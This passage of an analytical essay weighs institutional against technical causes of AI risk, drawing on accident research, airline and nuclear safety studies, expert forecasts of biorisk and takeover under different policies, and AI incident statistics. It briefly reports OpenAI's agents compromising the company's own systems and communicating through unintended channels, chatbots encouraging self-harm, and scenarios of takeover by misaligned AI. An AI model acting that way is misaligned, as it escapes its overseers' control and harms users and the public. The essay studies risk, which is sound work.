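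The follow-up separates the argument about slow effects on jobs from the argument about misuse. A hospital may need years to introduce an AI system safely, but a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers doesn't have to reorganise anything or get a regulator's approval. Slow adoption therefore protects people from the mistakes of careful organisations much better than from deliberate attacks. Resilience helps against attacks, but only if defenders act in time.

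*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies. It also rejects the idea that AI is merely a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. If AI systems begin to pursue their own goals, the institutions that adopt them may no longer decide how to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits current products better than it fits the systems whose dangers people most dispute.

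### Do complex systems fail whatever managers do?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that good management cannot keep some dangerous technologies safe. He looked at whether a system is complex and whether it is tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in.

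The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had both features. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling water because they believed the reactor had too much. Each fault was small, but together they caused part of the core to melt.

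Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, however rare they are. He thought that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and that an organisation can't fully have both. Adding safety equipment may not help, because each new device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new threats, as Nichols and Wildavsky point out in *Nuclear Power Regulation*. Perrow thought that managers had little control over the risk, but that governments could still decide not to run the system at all. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

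Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found constant training, backups for people as well as machines, and leaders who put safety ahead of output. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. This is one answer to Perrow's contradiction, since the same crew could be centralised in routine work and decentralised in a crisis.

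But the researchers chose these organisations because they had good safety records. Others may follow the same practices and still have accidents. An aircraft carrier also has a large budget and no commercial competitors, so these studies are weak evidence of whether a company under market pressure could maintain the same practices.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This case favoured the Berkeley group, because the military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war. Sagan nevertheless found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an airbase in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled fighters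 carrying nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland. It had been monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a technical fault. If one of the bombs had caused a nuclear explosion at the base, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as in an attack, so a flight meant to prevent false alarms could have caused one. Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more than the Berkeley group. He also found that organisations learned less from near misses than they should have, because people protected themselves and their units from blame.

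No bomb exploded, though, and either skill or luck could explain that. If the chance of accidental nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one. At 2% a year, it would still have had a 40% chance. A long period without a disaster therefore can't show that a system is safe enough when a single failure would be a catastrophe.

### Airline profits and accidents

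Where accidents are more common, researchers can measure what affects them. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to find out whether those in financial trouble were less safe. She measured financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, so that the cost of those accidents could not explain a low margin. Her model multiplies an airline's number of flights by an accident rate that depends on its margin, the length of its flights, its experience and the conditions it flies in. The average rate for all airlines can also change from year to year.

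Lower profits were associated with more accidents. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in profit margin, the typical spread in Rose's data, reduced the expected accident rate by 7.4%. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect became larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. Such a comparison cancels out an airline's lasting qualities, so the link is unlikely to exist simply because good managers produce both profits and safety.

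The table shows how the effect varied with airline size. The accident figures follow from Rose's comparison of each airline with itself, and the incident figures cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. An incident is a hazardous event that causes no death, serious injury or major damage.

| Flights a year | Airlines | Accident rate if the margin rises 7.6 points | Reported incidents if the margin rises 1 point |
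|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | 19% lower | 4–8% lower |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | 13% lower | 2–3% lower |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | 5% lower, but possibly no effect | About 1% higher |

Chance could explain the differences in accidents between the size groups, but the differences in incidents are too large for that. Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, watches them more closely. The figure for large airlines may also be higher because careful airlines may report more of their incidents.

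Financial pressure therefore made these airlines less safe, probably through decisions about maintenance, training and equipment. Rose had no data on those decisions, so she could not separate the pressure from the choices it influenced. Her study has the same difficulty as example C, where pressure on developers weakened their safety effort.

Financial pressure differs from competition, however. After the United States freed airlines to choose their own fares and routes in 1978, nine new airlines in Rose's sample entered the market, but accident risk did not rise. Conditions shared by the whole industry mattered far more than any airline's finances. In a version of Rose's model with a steady trend, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year, so the typical difference in profits had about the same effect as one year of the trend. Over the whole period, the trend reduced the rate by nearly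 90%. It reflects improvements in aircraft, air traffic control and regulation. All of this was external to any single airline, but public agencies had chosen much of it.

Later research found a more complicated link with profits. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports on Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% that profits deviated from the target. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the target, perhaps because a small saving on safety could then determine whether the airline hit it. If AI developers behave similarly, the riskiest one may be a company about to catch up with a rival rather than the one furthest behind.

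### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Nuclear power is a more direct test of market pressure. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. Suppose that unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. The estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of 0.1 events a year, which is the 0.4 drop at the sold reactors minus the 0.3 drop at the others. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed equally without the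 sales.

Hausman (2014) reports that safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned changes in power, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Other economists had found that the sold reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points, and running more might have given them more chances to go wrong.

She attributes the improvement to safety becoming profitable. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so every day of operation earned the new owners a lot of money, and an unsafe event could shut the reactor for months. The old utilities had less to lose from a shutdown because regulated prices would cover their costs. Private ownership may not be essential to this kind of improvement. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites research on Indian states that transferred management of their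 coal plants to autonomous companies that the states still owned. Forced outages fell by 25%.

The improvement in nuclear safety may be smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated her analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that market pressure had made the reactors less safe, but they disagree about whether it made them safer or had no clear effect.

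Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep running the plant after a warning sign, and the profit motive would work against safety. It might also work against safety at a plant about to close, because the owner would have little future income to protect. Rose's weakest airlines were in a similar position.

Other evidence suggests that regulation matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American reactor licensing, finds that the longer regulators took to review a reactor before it could operate, the fewer reportable safety events it later had, even after allowing for many other differences. The industry also polices itself. Wolak and Taylor attribute part of the industry's success to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit that the industry pays to monitor plants and give them strong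 incentives to reduce risk. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, so each owner has a reason to care how the others behave.

### What carries over to AI

Market pressure made financially weak airlines less safe, but it made nuclear plants safer or had no effect on their safety. The main difference is whether an unsafe company suffers from its own failures soon enough to notice. AI developers sometimes do, as when OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own systems. But a developer may lose very little if criminals misuse its model against strangers, or if a flaw causes harm only years later. Customers may not correct this either. Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality they offer, and attributes this to market failures. Airline passengers at least share the risk of a crash, whereas an AI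 system may harm people who were never its customers.

AI developers have no regulator with the FAA's decades of experience and its power to ground a fleet, so Hausman's optimistic result doesn't transfer to AI as it stands. It does suggest what a strong regulator could achieve, because the desire for profit that leads a company to cut corners can also make it careful if unsafe systems have to shut down.

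The lack of data is another obstacle. Rose's sample contained about 980 accidents, roughly 120 of them fatal, and her main estimate was still uncertain. There are only a few leading AI developers, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. A study like hers could measure minor AI incidents, but their link to catastrophe would remain an assumption, as it does in nuclear power.

The aviation industry also had time to learn from its accidents, because it could investigate each crash and fix the cause in thousands of other aircraft. Its accident rate fell 7% a year and took about ten years to halve, while the leading AI model changes about every seven weeks. Learning from accidents works for AI failures from which people can recover, but it can't protect them if the first serious failure is irreversible.

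Perrow's theory may apply to AI better than the statistics do, because it depends on how a system is built. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through channels that nobody had meant them to use, which is the kind of hidden interaction he described. Developers may not be able to remove that complexity, but they have considerable control over coupling. They can make agents wait for human approval, leave time between building a model and using it to build the next, or keep agents off the internet, as OpenAI did when it resumed training in October. These measures all slow the work, so a developer with a close rival has a reason to drop them.

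## What experts forecast with and without safety measures

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to study, but they can ask experts how likely one would be under different conditions. In conditional forecasting, an expert estimates the probability of some harm, then estimates it again assuming that AI has gained a certain capability, and a third time assuming both that capability and certain safety measures. The difference between the first two estimates is how much the expert expects the capability to raise the risk, and the difference between the last two is how much the expert expects the measures to lower it.

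### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* applies this method to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2025 the Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table shows the median expert's answers.

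| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same capability, with safety measures | 0.4% |

The capability adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the measures remove 0.85 points, or 89% of the increase. The study also reports a risk of 1.5%, but that figure is for a different capability, AI matching the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, so subtracting 0.4% from it would mix two scenarios.

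The 89% is calculated from medians, so it need not match what a typical expert believes. Suppose three experts all forecast a baseline risk of 0.3%. They forecast 0.5%, 1.25% and 5% with the capability, and 0.4%, 0.3% and 3% with both the capability and the measures. The medians are the same as in the table, but these experts expect the measures to remove 50%, 100% and 43% of the added risk, a median of 50%.

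### Who would have to act

The measures require both AI companies and governments to act. AI companies would make their models harder to jailbreak, and developers of frontier models would have to keep the weights private. Governments of major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders for signs of danger.

A developer can strengthen its own safeguards and keep its weights private, but it can't make rivals do the same or control DNA sellers. The 89% is therefore what developers and governments could achieve together. Since the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by only about four months in 2026, a careful developer acting alone would probably achieve much less.

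To calculate variance shares for this risk, we need the three medians and one more number, the risk with the measures but without the capability. Suppose that risk is 0.3%, the same as the baseline, and that the capability and the measures are independent, each with a 50% chance of being present. The capability then accounts for 43% of the variance in annual risk, the measures for 28%, and their interaction for the rest. But if the capability is certain to arrive, the measures account for all of the variance. For someone who expects AI to reach this level whatever happens, the remaining uncertainty is therefore about policy.

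This calculation treats the baseline as the risk without the capability. That is only roughly right, because the baseline forecasts set no conditions about AI, and some experts may have expected the capability by 2028.

### Slow and rapid progress

Another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, varies only the speed of progress. In its slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert puts the chance of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The chances by 2030 are 0.08% and 1%.

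Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. So part of the fivefold difference by 2100 depends on how quickly institutions respond. If governments could prepare in half the time, rapid progress might add less risk, but the two scenarios don't show how much less.

### The risk of takeover under different policies

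Forecasters can also compare outcomes under different policies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated humanity's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under several policies, assuming each began in early 2029.

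The figures in the table come from Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, but Lifland's chances of avoiding a takeover are shown here as chances of a takeover. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of the chance that each policy will happen.

| Policy | Length of takeoff | Chance of takeover | Chance the policy happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown with open research | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
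| B: sabotage of China's AI programme to gain time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

By these estimates, moving from D to C, which depends on the leading lab, would lower the risk by 15 percentage points. Domestic regulation would lower it by another 5, and an international agreement by 27 more. The leading lab's restraint would account for about a third of the total reduction and the agreement for more than half, though these shares could change if the steps were taken in a different order.

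Lifland is not confident in the exact numbers, but he is confident that policy A is substantially better than B, C or D. Even within his group, AI Futures Project, estimates of the benefit of domestic regulation vary. In the example Gan used to calibrate his simulations, the group's risk estimate falls from 75% to about 40% with a well-run system of outside risk assessment, while Lifland's estimate for policy C+ is 55%. Risk estimates also vary for policy A, the recommended policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under policy A, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

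The paper rates the most dangerous policy as the most likely and the safest as improbable. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from policy D to policy A would lower the overall risk of takeover by 4.7 points. By these estimates, a campaign for an agreement could be worthwhile even if it would probably fail.

Even causes that strongly affect the probability of a takeover explain little of the variance in whether one happens, as with accidents in example A. If we weight the five policies by the midpoints of their odds and ignore all other outcomes, the overall risk of a takeover is 61%, and policy explains only about 9% of the variance in whether it happens. The other 91% comes from uncertainty that remains under any given policy, such as how hard it is to align AI.

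### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

Researchers also need to know which conditions to ask about. To find them, the Institute developed conditional trees between 2022 and 2023, in a study with 21 AI experts and a group of superforecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) gives the study's "ultimate question" as whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers used interviews to produce 75 questions about earlier events that might change people's answer.

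A question is useful if its answer would probably change the forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% and the chance of some warning sign by 2030 at 20%. If the forecast would rise to 13% with the sign and fall to 3% without it, it will move by 3.2 percentage points on average. If it would only rise to 5.4% or fall to 4.9%, the average movement is 0.16 points, so there is little reason to wait for the answer.

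Some questions were about conditions, such as whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030. Others were about responses, such as whether anyone would shut down an AI system before 2050 because it was seeking power. The Institute found that questions from the trees that would be answered by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as comparable AI questions on forecasting platforms. This result came from only eight superforecasters.

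A forecasting question can be informative without identifying what causes the risk. If forecasters learned that someone had shut down a power-seeking AI, they might raise their forecast of extinction because they would know that such systems exist, even though the shutdown itself would probably have made people safer. Conditional trees therefore help forecasters decide what to watch for, but don't show which policies would reduce the risk.

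### Carlsmith's six steps

Estimates of the total risk vary widely. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates range from 5% to 10%. In another of the Institute's studies, experts who were worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These totals don't show whether people disagree about the technology or about how institutions will handle it.

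Breaking the total risk into steps can help show where experts disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build powerful AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
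| Building it so that it doesn't seek power is much harder than building a dangerous but attractive version | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes great damage | 65% |
| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%, so halving any one of them would halve the total. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. For a single developer, external forces mostly determine the first two steps. The third depends on how hard the technical problem is and on the research people do on it. The fourth and fifth depend more on choices about what to release and how to respond when something goes wrong.

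*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay, notes that reviewers who used Carlsmith's framework reached totals that differed by a factor of about a million. Most of that gap must lie below Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, because a reviewer who was certain of every step would reach 100%, which is only 20 times as high. The lowest total must therefore have been at least about 50,000 times smaller than his.

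Moderate disagreement at every step can produce such a gap. If one reviewer gives each step 90% and another gives each 10%, their totals are 53% and one in a million. But one extremely low probability could have much the same effect, so readers can't tell from the totals alone which steps caused the disagreement. Most of the gap probably comes from the later steps, which concern how hard alignment is, what developers release and whether people can recover from mistakes. Even a reviewer who gave each of the first two steps 10% would lower the total by a factor of only 100 compared with someone who was certain of both.

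Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that people misjudge such chains because a single low probability is enough to make the total low. Suppose six steps must all happen, and each has a true probability of either 90% or 10%, with equal odds. The chance that all six happen averages 1.6%. But there is a 98% chance that at least one step is at 10%, and then the total can't exceed 6%. In the remaining 2% of cases, the total is 53%. An average of 1.6% can therefore combine many fairly safe possible worlds with a few very dangerous ones. Finding out which kind of world we live in could matter more than refining the average.

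### When conditional forecasts mislead

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* also contains a tree of scenarios that begins with competition. It gives intense competition a 60% chance and mild competition 40%, but only among futures in which an AI catastrophe happens. To find out how competition affects the risk, we also need the overall probability of intense competition. If that is also 60%, the intensity of competition makes no difference to the risk. If it is 40%, a catastrophe is 2.25 times as likely under intense competition as under mild competition.

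A forecast that assumes a safety measure is adopted can show lower risk even if the measure does nothing, because adoption may be a sign of other things that reduce risk. Suppose governments are alert in half of all possible worlds and inattentive in the other half. The risk of an epidemic is 0.5% in the alert worlds and 1.5% in the others. Alert governments adopt a certain safety measure 80% of the time and inattentive ones 20% of the time, but the measure has no effect. A perfect forecaster would still give a risk of 0.7% with the measure and 1.3% without it, because alert governments are more likely to adopt it.

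The policy forecasts could have the same problem. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) orders a similar set of plans by the political will each requires. Governments willing to agree to a long international slowdown would probably be careful in other ways too. Lifland reduces this problem by assuming that someone attempts each policy from the same date. The Institute similarly asked its experts to assume a capability and then consider the measures. But forecasters may still imagine a more responsible world when they imagine a strict policy.

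Agreement among forecasters may also reflect shared assumptions. Biosecurity experts read many of the same studies, so 46 similar answers are weaker evidence than 46 independent ones. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend checking how accurate experts' past judgements were and modelling how the steps in a scenario depend on each other. They say published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook those dependencies.

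### Checking forecasts of rare events

As with accidental nuclear war, years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk. The chance of ten years without a human-caused epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Forecasts of the risk with and without safety measures are even harder to check, because nobody can observe both outcomes.

Researchers can at least test forecasts about earlier steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the results of a mid-2025 randomised trial of whether access to LLMs improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028, which suggests that AI helped less than they had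 expected. They also predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold improvement in skills. The trial couldn't test the link between laboratory skill and harm.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already done so on the study's own test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, their estimate for 2028 should have risen from 0.3% towards 1.5%. But they could also have concluded that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought, and the laboratory trial partly supports that view. Touzet and colleagues similarly call capability scores an input to a risk model rather than a measure of risk.

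This timing mistake doesn't directly change the 89% estimate for the safety measures, because the experts made that forecast assuming AI already had the capability. But experts who underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have overestimated how well safeguards would hold as models became more capable.

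## What incident data show and what data would separate the causes

Records of harm that AI has already caused offer another check on such forecasts. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, an open archive whose editors review reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm. They recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports 149 incidents for 2023, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Reported incidents grew by about 55% in both 2024 and 2025.

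The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second collection that automatically gathers news reports in several languages. It contains 435 incidents for January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. The number of incidents recorded therefore depends on who counts them and how.

### Harm, use and visibility

A rising count does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that any such count mixes three quantities:

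reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by a factor of 2.4. If use and reporting rates had stayed the same, harm per use would have risen by the same factor. If use had instead grown tenfold, harm per use would have fallen by 76%. If journalists had also become twice as likely to report each harm, harm per use would have fallen by 88%.

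Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encouraged or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of that increase must come from entries that covered many conversations at once, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company can therefore make the record look far worse by publishing an honest estimate than by publishing nothing.

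Journalists also notice some harms more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children drawn from three public databases, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. Well-known companies also get more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' official disclosures and finds that OpenAI appears in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI might be less careful than others, but it also has an enormous number of users and attracts a lot of attention.

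A careful developer may look worse than a careless one in the public record. For example, the careful developer might detect and report nine of its 10 incidents, while the careless one reports only six of its 20. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for AI misbehaviour in posts on the social network X, concludes that without developers' internal monitoring data, nobody can tell how many cases go unreported.

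The way researchers classify incidents can also favour one explanation of their causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns each incident one main failure, the one closest to the harm. Under that rule, the recorded cause of the Uber crash would be the disabled brake, not the pressure that led engineers to disable it. Safety decisions usually come closer to the harm than competition does, so a database built this way will tend to attribute incidents to institutional choices. Legally required reports should reveal more, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed companies to reconstructing the chain of events behind a serious incident and analysing its root cause.

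### Use has grown faster than incidents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use to account for growth in use. Trout works for a company that insures AI. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on rule-breaking by users. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending.

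From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold, or about 100% a year, and the usage index rose 19-fold, or about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated this rate after leaving out one or two of the data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. Trout and colleagues found that the rate fell by 91% when they compared entries in the AI Incident Database with business spending, because spending grew 25-fold. It fell by only about 12% between 2024 and 2025 when they compared OpenAI's moderation figures with the number of messages its users sent, which at least limits the comparison to one company. The moderation figures also include harms that OpenAI prevented, and they rise when a company gets better at catching offenders. Trout and colleagues have only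 three yearly figures, with some data missing for 2023, and they suspect that journalists report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

Even a real fall in the rate could have several causes. Developers may have improved their safeguards, which would be an institutional choice, or more capable models may make fewer mistakes. The mix of uses may also have changed. Google now puts AI into its ordinary searches, and if most new use is as harmless as that, the average rate falls without any product becoming safer. Total incidents still rose despite the lower rate because use grew so much.

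The incident rate can also fall while harms get worse, because each incident counts as one, however severe. Trout and colleagues believe that the most severe incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

### A comparison of ten countries

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses incident records to study governments in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, it compares whether the database contained any AI incident with the country's score for online public services the year before, on a United Nations scale from 0 to 1.

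Like Rose with airlines, he compares each country only with itself in other years, a method called country fixed effects. This removes lasting differences between countries, such as whether their journalists write in English. He also removes a steady yearly trend, so two things that only rise together over time don't appear connected.

Countries were less likely to have a recorded incident after their online services improved. When the online services score rose by 0.1, the likelihood fell by about 10 percentage points (standard error 5 points), which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method gave a significant result, but it could use only six of the ten countries because the other four had incidents every year or never. Better online services made no clear difference to the number of incidents per person.

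Niu suggests that efficient digital administrations deal with AI failures internally, so the public hears about fewer of them. He does not conclude that digital government makes AI safer, but his data would look the same if failures had really become rarer. Controlling for a steady trend also doesn't remove sudden changes that affect every country, such as the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. The study doesn't measure competition or developers' policies, but it does show that a measure of publicity doesn't measure risk, even when each country is compared with itself.

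### Why complete records would not be enough

Even if every developer recorded every incident and every use, the causes would be hard to separate, partly because many of them changed together. Between 2023 and 2025, models became more capable, investment rose, competition intensified and safety techniques improved. If, for example, capability and safeguards each rose by one unit a year while incidents per use fell by 30% a year, there could be more than one explanation. Safeguards could have cut the rate by 30% a year while capability had no effect, or capability could have doubled the rate each year while safeguards cut the doubled rate by 65%. More years of the same pattern would not show which explanation was right.

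Developers also change their policies in response to danger. Suppose a company averages two incidents a month and tightens its rules whenever it has five or more. The next month will average two again even if the new rules do nothing, so the rules will seem to have cut incidents by at least 60%. If the developers with the most dangerous models adopt the strictest safeguards, a comparison between companies can make those safeguards look harmful even if they reduce risk, because the companies using them have more incidents.

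Another difficulty is that one developer's policy affects the others' incidents. For example, developers A and B might each have 10 cases of misuse a year. A then tightens its safeguards and its cases fall to four, but some of the people it turns away go to B, whose cases rise to 14. A researcher who uses B as the comparison would credit A's policy with preventing 10 cases, because A's cases fell by six while B's rose by four, but the total fell by only two.

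### How long a comparison would take

There are also very few leading developers. Suppose five strict developers each have one serious incident a year, five lax ones each have two, and the incidents are independent. How long would it take to detect this difference?

The strict group can expect 5T incidents in T years and the lax group 10T. Counts of rare, independent events follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about 0.5 whatever its average. The expected gap between the two square roots is

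√(10T) − √(5T) = 0.926√T

and its standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.707. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the expected gap must be 2.80 standard deviations. This gives

T = (2.80 × 0.707 / 0.926)² ≈ 4.6 years

By then the strict group would have had about 23 incidents and the lax group about 46. At the pace of recent years, the leading AI model would have changed about 34 times, so the policies being compared would be long out of date.

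Halving the number of incidents is a large effect. If strict policies prevented only a fifth of them, the comparison would take about 35 years. Incidents also tend to cluster, as when Anthropic disclosed three break-ins at once. If clustering doubled the variance of the counts, the comparison that assumes halving would take over nine years.

If developers' incident rates also differ for reasons unrelated to policy, typically by a factor of 1.6, ten developers are too few for those differences to average out. The chance of detecting the effect of policy would then stay below 80% even with unlimited years of data.

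Finding a difference would not show that policy caused it either. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to fully explain a difference. When one group has twice the risk of the other, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Popularity, for instance, could fully explain the lax group's doubled risk only if it were associated with both lax policy and incidents by a factor of at least 3.4 each.

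Differences in reporting could matter just as much. If each group reports between 30% and 90% of its incidents, a reported ratio of two is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 6. At the low end, the strict developers would have more incidents than the others.

### Laws as natural experiments

Researchers would learn more from policy changes that developers did not choose. A new law can force such changes on some developers before others, or only on those above a certain size. Researchers could then compare the change in incidents at covered developers with the change at the rest, as Hausman did with nuclear reactors. Both groups would need to have kept incident records in the same way since well before the law took effect.

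The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027, after California's similar SB 53. Illinois SB 315 could add another start date. The state laws provide less variation than their different start dates suggest. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's and New York's laws each apply to only a handful of frontier developers. If these are largely the same companies, California's law will already have changed their conduct before New York's begins.

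Developers also sell the same models everywhere. If New York's law leads a company to test a model more thoroughly, people in Texas benefit too. A comparison between the two states might find no effect because the law improved safety in both.

A reporting law most directly affects how many incidents are reported, so reports can rise even as incidents fall. Suppose a law reduces a developer's incidents from 10 a year to eight but raises the share it reports from 30% to 90%. Reports would rise from three to more than seven. To evaluate such a law, researchers need an outcome measured independently of its reporting rules, such as tests by outsiders or insurance claims. They also may not have access to the reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the state laws do not require public disclosure, and that European reports go to different authorities that have no duty to combine or publish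 them.

If a law covers only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, researchers could also compare developers just below the threshold with those just above it, such as those earning $480 million and $520 million. These developers should be similar in most other respects, so a sharp difference in their incidents would probably come from the law. But few developers are likely to be that close to the threshold, and some might stay below it on purpose. Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 was about 130 times the threshold, so researchers might learn little about the companies whose models matter most.

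### Data that developers could provide

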